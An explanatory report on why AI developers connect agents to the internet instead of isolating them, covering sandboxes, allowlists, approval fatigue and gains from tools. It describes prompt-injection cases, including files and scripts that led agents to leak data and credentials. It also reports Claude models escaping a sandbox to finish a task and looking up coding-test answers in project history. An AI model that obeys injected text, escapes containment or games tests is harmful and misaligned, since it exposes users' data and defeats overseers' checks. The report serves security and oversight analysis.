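# Why AI developers connect capable systems to the internet instead of isolating them

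## What containing an AI system means and how far developers have moved from it

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can reach, whatever it tries to do. A developer can run a system on a computer with no network connection, let it contact a few approved addresses, or give it access to the open internet and the user's passwords. Since 2021, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have moved a long way towards the open end of that range, though both warn of the risks in their documentation. Their reasons are hard to compare without a shared vocabulary, because a "connected" system may only look up train times or may run a company's servers.

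### Agents and the limits on them

A model is the trained program at the centre of such a system. A language model takes in text and produces text. If someone wants a dinner reservation, the model can write a polite message to the restaurant, but the person still has to send it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced add-on tools for the chatbot, says that the text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them.

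Tool use supplies that process by letting a model call outside software, such as a search engine, a browser or an email account. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model processes next.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in this way over many steps, with little or no human input between them. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) trace the loop for a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software first combines the request with the tool descriptions and the user's location, which it takes from stored memory. The model outputs a call to a weather service, the software runs the call and appends the forecast, and the model outputs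 a second call that writes the file. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches a maximum number of steps.

In Anthropic's example, an agent handles expense claims by transcribing photos of receipts, extracting the amounts and filing the claim through the company's system. Without tools, it could read a receipt but not file the claim. Anthropic also counts the harness and the environment as parts of an agent. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

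Containment works mainly by restricting the environment an AI system runs in. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the system can use. An agent that sorts holiday photos in a sandbox can open only the photo folder, so a bad command may delete the photos but not the tax records stored elsewhere on the laptop. An allowlist specifies the only network addresses a system may contact.

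Allowlists can permit more than their writers intend. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Its allowlist had to include Anthropic's servers because the product cannot run without them. An outsider showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The data left even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to every function there.

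An approval prompt is a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for a browsing agent, describes a typical case in which the agent drafts an email requesting a password reset, then checks with the user before sending it. This form of supervision depends on the user paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of such prompts.

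Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, file or message that gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an agent searching an inbox may open an email containing instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The agent may comply because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as text in the same transcript. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they examined.

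Blast radius is the most damage a system could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read a calendar might reveal its owner's appointments, and one that can also edit the calendar might delete them all. Anthropic treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing as capabilities and access expand.

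### A ladder of access

Network access can be divided into roughly six levels. At the lowest, the system has *no network*. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter ran programs for ChatGPT users behind a firewall, and early users could still solve mathematical problems, analyse data and convert files with it. OpenAI acknowledged that the lack of internet access limited the tool, but considered this the right initial tradeoff. The programs that such a system runs cannot contact anyone, though the system can give outdated answers or damage the files in its workspace, and a person may act on its bad advice.

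A system given *stored pages only* can look things up, such as how a software library works, without contacting the websites themselves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searches the web this way by default, using an index of results that the company maintains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Stored copies go out of date, however, and can still contain prompt injections. OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

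*Reading the live web* is the first rung with live internet access, the ability to send requests to real websites and services. At this rung, a system can look up current prices and news. ChatGPT's 2023 browser had this level of access. It could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this limit reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Even a read-only request can leak data, because the web address can contain it. If an injected instruction gets the agent to open an address that ends in the user's phone number, the site's owner receives the number.

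The next step away from containment is to let the system act in a browser logged in to the user's accounts. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how Claude can operate a computer as a person would, by moving a cursor, clicking and typing on a virtual keyboard. Anthropic released this ability as a public beta in 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*). An agent with access to a user's accounts can order groceries or clear out a mailbox, so its mistakes have real consequences. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled likely uses and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm actions cut the risk from such mistakes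 by about 90%.

Prompt injection was harder to suppress. Attacks succeeded against Operator in 62% of 31 test scenarios with no mitigations and in 23% with the final ones. OpenAI built the test set from attacks that had worked on older versions of the model, so neither figure estimates how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Later that year, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent that could browse and use other tools on its own computer, with the user stepping in to log in to sites.

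Software developers often want *a command line with open network and credentials*. A command line is a text window through which a person or program can run almost any software on a machine, and credentials are passwords and digital keys. An agent with both can install programs, test its own code and change a live service. It can also easily be tricked into leaking credentials or other data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a case in which a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and a script in the report sends part of the user's work to an attacker's server. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents outside. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Codex also offers a full access mode, which runs the agent without a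 sandbox or approval prompts. OpenAI labels this mode "not recommended" and put the word "dangerously" in the command that turns it on.

The systems furthest from containment are agents that run all the time across a person's accounts. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, works across local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web services, and people have used agents of this type to control smart homes and trade shares. OpenAI sells a consumer version called dots, a rival to Meta's Muse, and gives each dot its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot noticing that a recently bought television has dropped in price and, once the user approves, starting a refund request. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026)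 presented shared agents for offices that keep working while staff are away.

An agent like this can go wrong while nobody is watching, and an error can persist after the session in which it began. If an injection is saved to the agent's memory, the software reloads it at every start. Third-party add-ons give attackers another way in. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release, five of them critical, and report that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons in February 2026.

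A single product can have several levels of network access. Codex ranges from no network to full access depending on its settings. Its cloud version downloads software with the network on during a setup phase, then removes any stored secrets before the agent starts work offline. Access can also differ widely between tools in one product, so a firewall around one tool is little indication of how much damage the whole system could do. In March 2023 the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had cut ChatGPT's code tool off from the internet for safety, while a partnership with Zapier, a company that links apps together, gave ChatGPT access to more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. OpenAI's answer, in effect, was that it had designed plugins as the safer route to the outside world.

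### Training, testing, internal use and products

Developers make separate decisions about access for training, testing, internal use and customer products. During training, a developer adjusts the model according to how well its outputs score, so training can reinforce a harmful shortcut that works on a real website. During testing, people probe a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities and weak points, sometimes with its safeguards removed. In internal use, the developer's own staff use models to work on the company's code and servers. Products go to customers, whose machines and habits the developer does not control.

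Testing an agent in isolation is safer for bystanders but less realistic. OpenAI gave outside testers of Operator a live internet connection but advised them against tasks that could do real harm, and some of them built mock websites and mailboxes instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might therefore miss the worst cases.

A company can give its AI systems much more access internally than it does in the products it sells. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic judged that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage to be released.

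Whether and how Anthropic contains Claude depends on the product and who uses it. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and cannot reach the user's own files. Claude Code works on a programmer's machine, inside a sandbox that denies network access by default. The sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, since the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside it. Most Cowork users cannot evaluate code, so Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds only the folders the user has chosen to share.

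### Three sources of risk

Harm from a connected system can start with the user, the model or an outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic use nearly the same division. Misuse by the user ranges from deliberate fraud to carelessly telling the model to skip an annoying check. Misbehaviour by the model is harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company's engineers doubt that more capable models will simply be safer in this respect, because such models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down. Attacks from outside include prompt injection and ordinary hacking of the software around the model.

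Sources of failure can combine. In the credentials exercise, the attacker wrote the instructions but an employee typed them in, so a filter looking for suspicious web content had nothing to catch. Containment has an advantage in such cases because it works without identifying the source of the failure. If a password never enters the sandbox, neither a thief nor an overeager model can send it out. Training and filters make failure less likely but don't set that kind of limit. On one injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences.

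### From isolation to always-on agents

Much early writing about advanced AI assumed that developers would keep it on a sealed machine, with a few human operators and no internet access until someone had shown that the system was safe. A milder form of that expectation appears in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on one of the first experiments with browsing, which says that the burden of proof for web access should rise with a model's capabilities.

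As AI systems became more capable, developers gave them more access to the internet. Soon after ChatGPT gained web search, the World Economic Forum's *ChatGPT's web search and the path to AI agents* described search as a step towards agents and warned that market incentives might reduce human oversight. Developers kept some limits on that access. When Codex gained internet access in June 2025, OpenAI left the feature off by default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "complex tradeoffs" in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced in *Codex agent internet access*.

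| Date | System | How access widened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Nakano and colleagues let a model search the live web and follow links, but not fill in forms |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI adds a read-only browser and connections to outside services |
| October 2024 | Claude computer use | Anthropic opens control of a computer in public beta |
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI lets an agent shop and make bookings in a browser |
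| June 2025 | Codex | Users can switch on internet access for the cloud coding agent, as Willison noted |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI gives an agent its own computer and has users log in to sites for it |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw | An open-source agent reaches files, shell, email and calendars, as Pirch and colleagues describe |
| April 2026 | Workspace agents | OpenAI offers teams shared agents that run while users are away |
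| December 2026 | Dots | OpenAI extends its proactive personal agents to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide |

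## What a model gains from the internet and other tools

The simplest reason to connect an AI system to the internet and other tools is that it can do more with them. A tool's usefulness is the difference between what the same model achieves with and without it. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 60 with a search engine, search adds ten points on that test. This gain doesn't measure revenue, because sales also depend on price, marketing and what rivals offer.

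Developers often publish only a combined score for a model and its tools. A high score for an agent with a browser and a command line could come from a strong model, good tools or both. To separate the two effects, a tester has to run the same model on the same test with and without the tools, changing nothing else.

### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes several comparisons of this kind. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

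| Test | Task | Tools added | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects | Web search, page fetching, code execution | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Chartography | 100 tasks on specialised charts | Image cropping, a workspace for running code | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Writing code that builds industrial parts in 3D | Image cropping, a workspace for running code | 0.437 | 0.843 |
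| GDP.pdf | 100 professional tasks on long documents | Image cropping, a workspace for running code | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The largest gains came from tools that don't use the web. In Chartography, the model can read a survival curve or a wind diagram by cropping the image to enlarge one region, or by running code to analyse it. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of a part from several angles and writes a program that builds it. With tools, it can run the program, look at the result and correct its mistakes. Tools nearly doubled the model's score, which measures how much the finished shape overlaps with the target on a scale from 0 to 1.

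A sandbox with no network connection could supply both of these tools, so the two results are good evidence for giving a model somewhere to run code but no evidence for giving it internet access.

Tools do not always help. They made no difference to Fable 5.1's score on GDP.pdf, probably because the model already had the full documents in its input, though the earlier Fable 5 gained 4.4 points. The gain was small on ArXivMath, a set of 49 math problems from new research papers. Mythos 5.1 solved 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of five correct answers out of 196 over four runs per problem.

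Of these tests, only Humanity's Last Exam clearly involves web access, and the gain there was 4.1 points. Its questions are hard even for specialists and can't be answered with a quick search, so the exam probably understates the value of search for everyday questions. Anthropic also switched on search, page fetching and code execution together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

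Web access can also inflate a score, because an agent may find the answers online. Anthropic blocked websites that discuss the exam and had another model review every transcript for answers from such sites. Such checks miss some cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that a better check found nine more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and that the company lowered the model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic (2026) also cut Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Both corrections are small compared with a gain of four points, but some cheating may have gone undetected.

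Models that know less tend to gain more. In the scores that R&D World (2026) collected for the same exam, tools lifted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 rose from 42.7% to 60.0%, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Each developer ran its own tests with its own tools, so comparisons between companies are rough. Within Anthropic's range, stronger models gain less partly because they have fewer wrong answers to correct. But the share of those errors that tools corrected also fell, from about 16% for Opus 4.8 to about 10% for Fable 5.1.

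On Chartography, Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 by 13 points without tools, but by only about three with them. A crop tool can therefore make up for much of a model's weakness in reading charts. A better model can also make up for the lack of a crop tool. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the next version, lists that model's Chartography score without tools as 73.4%, against 44.8% for Fable 5.1 in the same comparison.

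Models will still need internet access as they improve. A more capable model may be able to see or calculate without a tool, but it can't know current facts, such as whether this evening's train is late, without looking them up.

### Where the gains come from

A model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, but a search tool lets it find current facts on newer pages. Fable 5.1's knowledge stops in June 2026, so it was already about two months out of date when Anthropic published its system card on 1 September.

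Search also provides *sources that a reader can check*. A model that answers from memory can be wrong without any outward sign. When Anthropic tested factual recall without sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A link lets the reader see where a claim came from, an idea that goes back to WebGPT in 2021. Testers now grade the quality of citations as well as accuracy, as in DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that the search company Perplexity took from real user queries. A citation helps only if the reader opens it, and the cited page may itself be wrong.

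For programmers, the main benefit is that the model can run and test code. A model without tools has to write a program in one attempt and can't find out whether it works, but an agent with a command line can run the program, read the error message, change a line and try again. This doesn't require internet access. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program's source code offline from the compiled program and its documentation. Fable 5.1's versions passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. The original programs are open source, so an agent with internet access might have downloaded the source code instead.

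*Installing software* usually requires a network. Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote, and if one is missing the program won't start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on confining the code that agents run, lists package registries and documentation servers among the addresses that agents legitimately need. A developer can install the packages in advance, as Codex's cloud version does, but only if someone knows which ones the task will require.

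Finally, access lets an agent finish a task instead of describing how to do it. OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of them in full. A model without a computer could only list the clicks and would complete none of the tasks, so almost all of the result on this type of work comes from access. The computer doesn't have to be online, though. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 reports a score on an offline set of tasks from a later version of the same test.

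Some tasks are impossible offline, however capable the model is. An offline model cannot check whether a website is down, buy a train ticket, reply to an email or deploy a fix to a live server, because the information or the system it needs to change is somewhere else.

### How much survives with less access

The comparisons in Anthropic's system card switch a whole set of tools on or off, so they don't measure the effect of each level of network access. They do give some idea of what an agent can still do at the lower levels.

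An agent can still crop images, run calculations and test code without a network. These abilities account for most of the gains on Chartography and BenchCAD, and all of the work in ProgramBench.

For the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a good index of stored pages would probably provide much of the benefit of live search, since the facts of chemistry or Roman history rarely change from week to week. It would help far less with prices, timetables or a fault that people started reporting this morning. How often an agent needs live pages depends on the job, and a single average across all tasks would hide these differences.

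Anthropic's test on Humanity's Last Exam provides better evidence about reading the live web, because Anthropic restricted web access even in its own test. The page-fetching tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results and links on earlier pages. The model therefore scored 65.0% without being able to open any address it wrote. Anthropic adopted the rule after internal tests without this limit, in which a model could send its own code through public web services. Those services ran the code outside the sandbox and let it make arbitrary requests, so a tool that seemed only to read pages gave the model something close to an open internet connection.

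An allowlist works well when someone can name the useful sites beforehand. A coding agent may need one registry and a few documentation sites, while an agent researching a rare disease may need a page that no one knew to list. The list also has to be precise, as the flaw in Claude Cowork showed. Wang and Zheng recommend rules that specify the host, path and type of request as well as the network address. A rule could then let an agent download a package without letting it upload a file.

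### One bug at three levels of access

Suppose a small online shop shows the wrong delivery date to customers abroad. The bug is in a date library, a package of ready-made code that the shop got from a public registry. The library's maintainers fixed the bug in a new version last week. The shop's owner doesn't know any of this and asks an agent to fix the dates.

Suppose first that the agent has a command line but no network access, as was the case for Codex at launch. The agent can read the shop's code, write a test that reproduces the wrong date and trace the error to the library. It can't find out that a new version of the library exists, or download it. So it writes a workaround that converts each date before the library processes it, and runs the tests until they pass. Customers now see the right date, but the shop has extra code that someone will need to understand and remove later.

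Next, the owner adds the registry and the library's documentation site to an allowlist. The agent reads the release notes, finds the fix and installs the new version. Two of the shop's tests fail because the maintainers renamed a function, so the agent looks up the new name, updates the shop's code and reruns the tests. This repair is cleaner, and the owner only has to review and publish it.

Wang and Zheng point out that an agent needs a connection to install packages but not to run the tests afterwards. Their software, Sandlock, can detect when the test program starts and cut off the network for the rest of the run. If the new package contained malicious code, that code could not send out the shop's data during the tests. During installation it would still have a connection, but only to the approved addresses.

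At the third level, the agent has *an open network and the owner's credentials*. It can search forums for other shops with the same problem, publish the repair to the live site and place a test order from a foreign address to check the date. If something breaks, it can restore the old version, so the owner has nothing left to do. However, the same credentials would let the agent take the shop offline or leak its customers' addresses.

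In this case the allowlist is enough for almost all the programming, and full access saves the owner one last step, which may take five minutes. A company that publishes hundreds of changes a day would need a team of people to do that step, so it would have a much stronger reason to remove it. Open search would also matter more if the cause of the fault were obscure, because the explanation might be on a site that nobody had thought to approve.

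### What developers gain inside their own companies

AI developers use agents themselves, so they can benefit from the agents' broad access before they sell anything. Unlike ordinary customers, they can use that access to speed up work on their next model.

Anthropic reports in *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026) that giving Claude broad internal access has made its developers more productive. It reasons that agents can now do work that used to require a person or a team, so keeping them out now means forgoing a lot of useful work.

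The most common measure of this productivity is the share of code that Claude writes. The share is 80% in the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and 90% in a headline from the news aggregator TokenFeed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), an article on Anthropic's August risk report, quotes a vaguer "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

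These percentages measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. For example, Claude may write all of a program for an engineer who gave precise instructions and threw away two bad drafts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

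Claude's role is also growing in research, which depends more on judgement. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reported that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. AI systems have also become good at repeating other people's research on public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later the test had become too easy to separate the best systems. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests can't show how much faster AI development has become.

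None of these figures isolates the value of access. An engineer at Anthropic in 2026 has both a better model and an agent with more permissions than in 2024, and either could explain the rise in output. Comparing staff who use sandboxed agents with staff who use unrestricted ones would help, and Anthropic may be able to do this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own account, its internal agents run under various combinations of sandboxes and lists of approved websites, and only some are sandboxed. OpenAI, by contrast, requires isolation for any internal job that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code, so it evidently thinks agents can do valuable work in isolation.

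### From more code to finished work

Anthropic reports a smaller gain from AI in the pace of its research than in the amount of code it produces. According to TokenFeed, the company measured an eightfold rise in productivity by counting lines of code, but thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In an internal survey, 130 employees put the improvement at about four times, and Anthropic believes the true number is somewhat lower. According to Benzinga, the company said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

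METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. If that is right, AI's contribution alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the effect was less than double. METR found that most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

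That is still a very large gain for a company in a fast-moving field, but much smaller than the code figures suggest. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had anticipated the gap. It argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. For instance, a programmer might ask for a small chart-drawing tool that saves ten minutes, which they would never have spent a day writing by hand. The tool adds hundreds of lines of code but barely improves the product.

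Sources agree less about how much staff productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a productivity boost about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, estimating that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. By that estimate, a real fourfold improvement would already have brought Anthropic close to double speed, which is a reason to doubt the survey. Employees may be reporting how much faster they finish the tasks that AI does well, while the rest of their work takes as long as before.

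Review is part of that remaining work, and more code can make it harder. FrontierCode, a test in which agents fix real open-source projects, fails any solution that changes files outside the scope of the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got its highest overall score at a medium effort setting. At higher settings its fixes were more often correct, but it also made more small changes that nobody had asked for, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Some of those changes were harmless or even helpful, but a maintainer would still have to read each one before accepting it.

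Nearly finished work can also take a lot of effort to complete. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, created by the legal software company Harvey, an agent reads a folder of emails and documents and drafts what a senior lawyer has requested. Fable 5.1 met about 91% of the requirements, but only 19% of its drafts met all of them. The other drafts might save a lawyer hours of writing, but someone has to find what is missing before the work goes to a client.

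## What restriction costs the people who build and use agents

Limits on an agent have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic cited these drawbacks to justify giving Claude more access, arguing that the balance now "tips heavily toward adoption", as long as developers can make the products safe.

The argument depends on four premises:

- Failures are becoming less likely.
- The most damage an agent could do is growing.
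- Keeping agents out of use costs more as they become more capable.
- Developers can put a ceiling on the damage.

Anthropic gives figures only for the likelihood of failure, such as the success rates of prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7. These figures cover one model at one time, so they show that attacks usually fail in tests, but not that they fail more often than before. Giving a more capable agent more access increases the possible damage, which hardly needs data to establish. The company describes its designs for limiting that damage and several incidents in which they failed, and it held back Claude Mythos Preview because the possible damage was still too great.

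The argument depends mostly on the premise about keeping agents out of use, which Anthropic does not quantify. The company writes that its developers are more productive with broad access, but it doesn't say how much productivity they would lose under tighter limits, or express that loss and the expected damage in a common unit, such as money. The conclusion may be right, but it is a judgement, and checking it requires looking at the actual losses from limits.

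### Four kinds of cost

Limiting a system's access takes time and work, and makes the system less useful. To set up a sandbox, someone has to decide which folders, addresses and commands an agent needs, and revise the list when the work changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

OpenAI's internal setup shows the upkeep that restrictions require. OpenAI (2026) keeps lists of addresses that Codex may and may not contact, and separate rules for individual commands. Administrators enforce a baseline that staff cannot override, and the company tracks how often the sandbox blocks an action or prompts the user, to help it adjust the rules. Smaller companies maintain their rules by hand. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic marketing article, describes an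 engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health who found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands.

*Interruptions* are the most visible drawback of restriction. An agent that asks for approval has to wait for the answer, which matters more as tasks get longer. Vorwerck also interviewed an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If the agent had needed manual approval, a single early request could have stopped the work until morning.

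Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let software handle approvals, instead of being interrupted for them, ship about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose the setting themselves, however, and people who produce a lot of code may be more likely to choose it.

Restrictions make some tasks impossible, such as running a test that has to contact a company's trial server. Anthropic says coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, command line and network.

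Finally, isolation can make it harder for a customer's security team to see what an agent is doing. Many companies install monitoring software on staff computers to spot suspicious programs. When such companies evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that isolated Claude. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company whose compliance rules require live monitoring might have to reject the more isolated product.

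Good logs can recover much of the lost visibility. OpenAI records what its staff ask Codex to do, which actions they approve and which connections the network rules block. When monitoring software raises an alert, an AI agent uses these logs to work out whether Codex was following instructions, making a harmless mistake or doing something worse. But few customers seem to have anything similar. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

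### What happens to a hundred prompts

Suppose Claude Code would normally ask for approval 100 times during a job. At the 93% approval rate in Anthropic's usage data, the user would accept 93 requests and refuse seven. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people spent about 142 seconds on 18 such decisions, or eight seconds each. At that pace, 100 requests would take 13 minutes, not counting the user's broken concentration or the time the agent spends waiting while the user is away.

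With the sandbox on, 84 of the prompts disappear and the remaining 16 take about two minutes. If all seven unwanted actions reach outside the sandbox, the user still sees them and refuses seven of the 16 requests. If they are spread evenly across the 100 prompts, about six go ahead without anyone seeing them, though they can affect only what the sandbox allows.

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the 84% reduction comes from the company's own staff. A customer whose projects need more outside connections would probably see a smaller one.

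In the claude.ai container, all 100 actions can run without the user's approval, because the code never touches the user's machine. Cowork's virtual machine also removes the need to judge individual commands, though the user must still approve access to folders. With automated approval, a second model checks the agent's planned actions, lets routine ones through and stops those that look risky. The user sees few prompts, but the second model can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

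A full access mode also produces no prompts, but it lets the seven actions that the user would have refused go ahead with nothing to limit their reach. The number of prompts therefore measures how much a safeguard interrupts people, but is a poor measure of how well the safeguard protects them.

### What a high approval rate says about attention

Users who approve 93% of a coding agent's requests may still be reading them, because most requests are harmless, such as running a test or creating a file. If two requests in a hundred are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 98. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97%. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

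Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was measuring their attention. To know which requests were dangerous, it replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

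This result is much better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to support making automated approval the default. But the detection rate was so low that real users would have to be several times more careful before manual approval was dependable.

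Developers' own accounts support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' approval prompts. Nearly half said they read them carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

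Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The largest share (36%) did so for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, and the smallest (21%) for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files. People may think a web request is harmless because it looks like reading, but it can also send data out.

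Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Approving actions this way was more common among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%), and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when read in full. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. A typical prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

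Experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by Claude. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

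That kind of supervision is better at catching wasted effort than sudden damage. A user can redirect an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

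### Attempts to ask less often

If people tire of prompts, they could decide common cases in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions.

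Another group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% for the group that saw every prompt.

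Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. They also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing rules, although the saving might grow over weeks of use. The comparison was not fully random because Yan recruited some people only for the group with rules.

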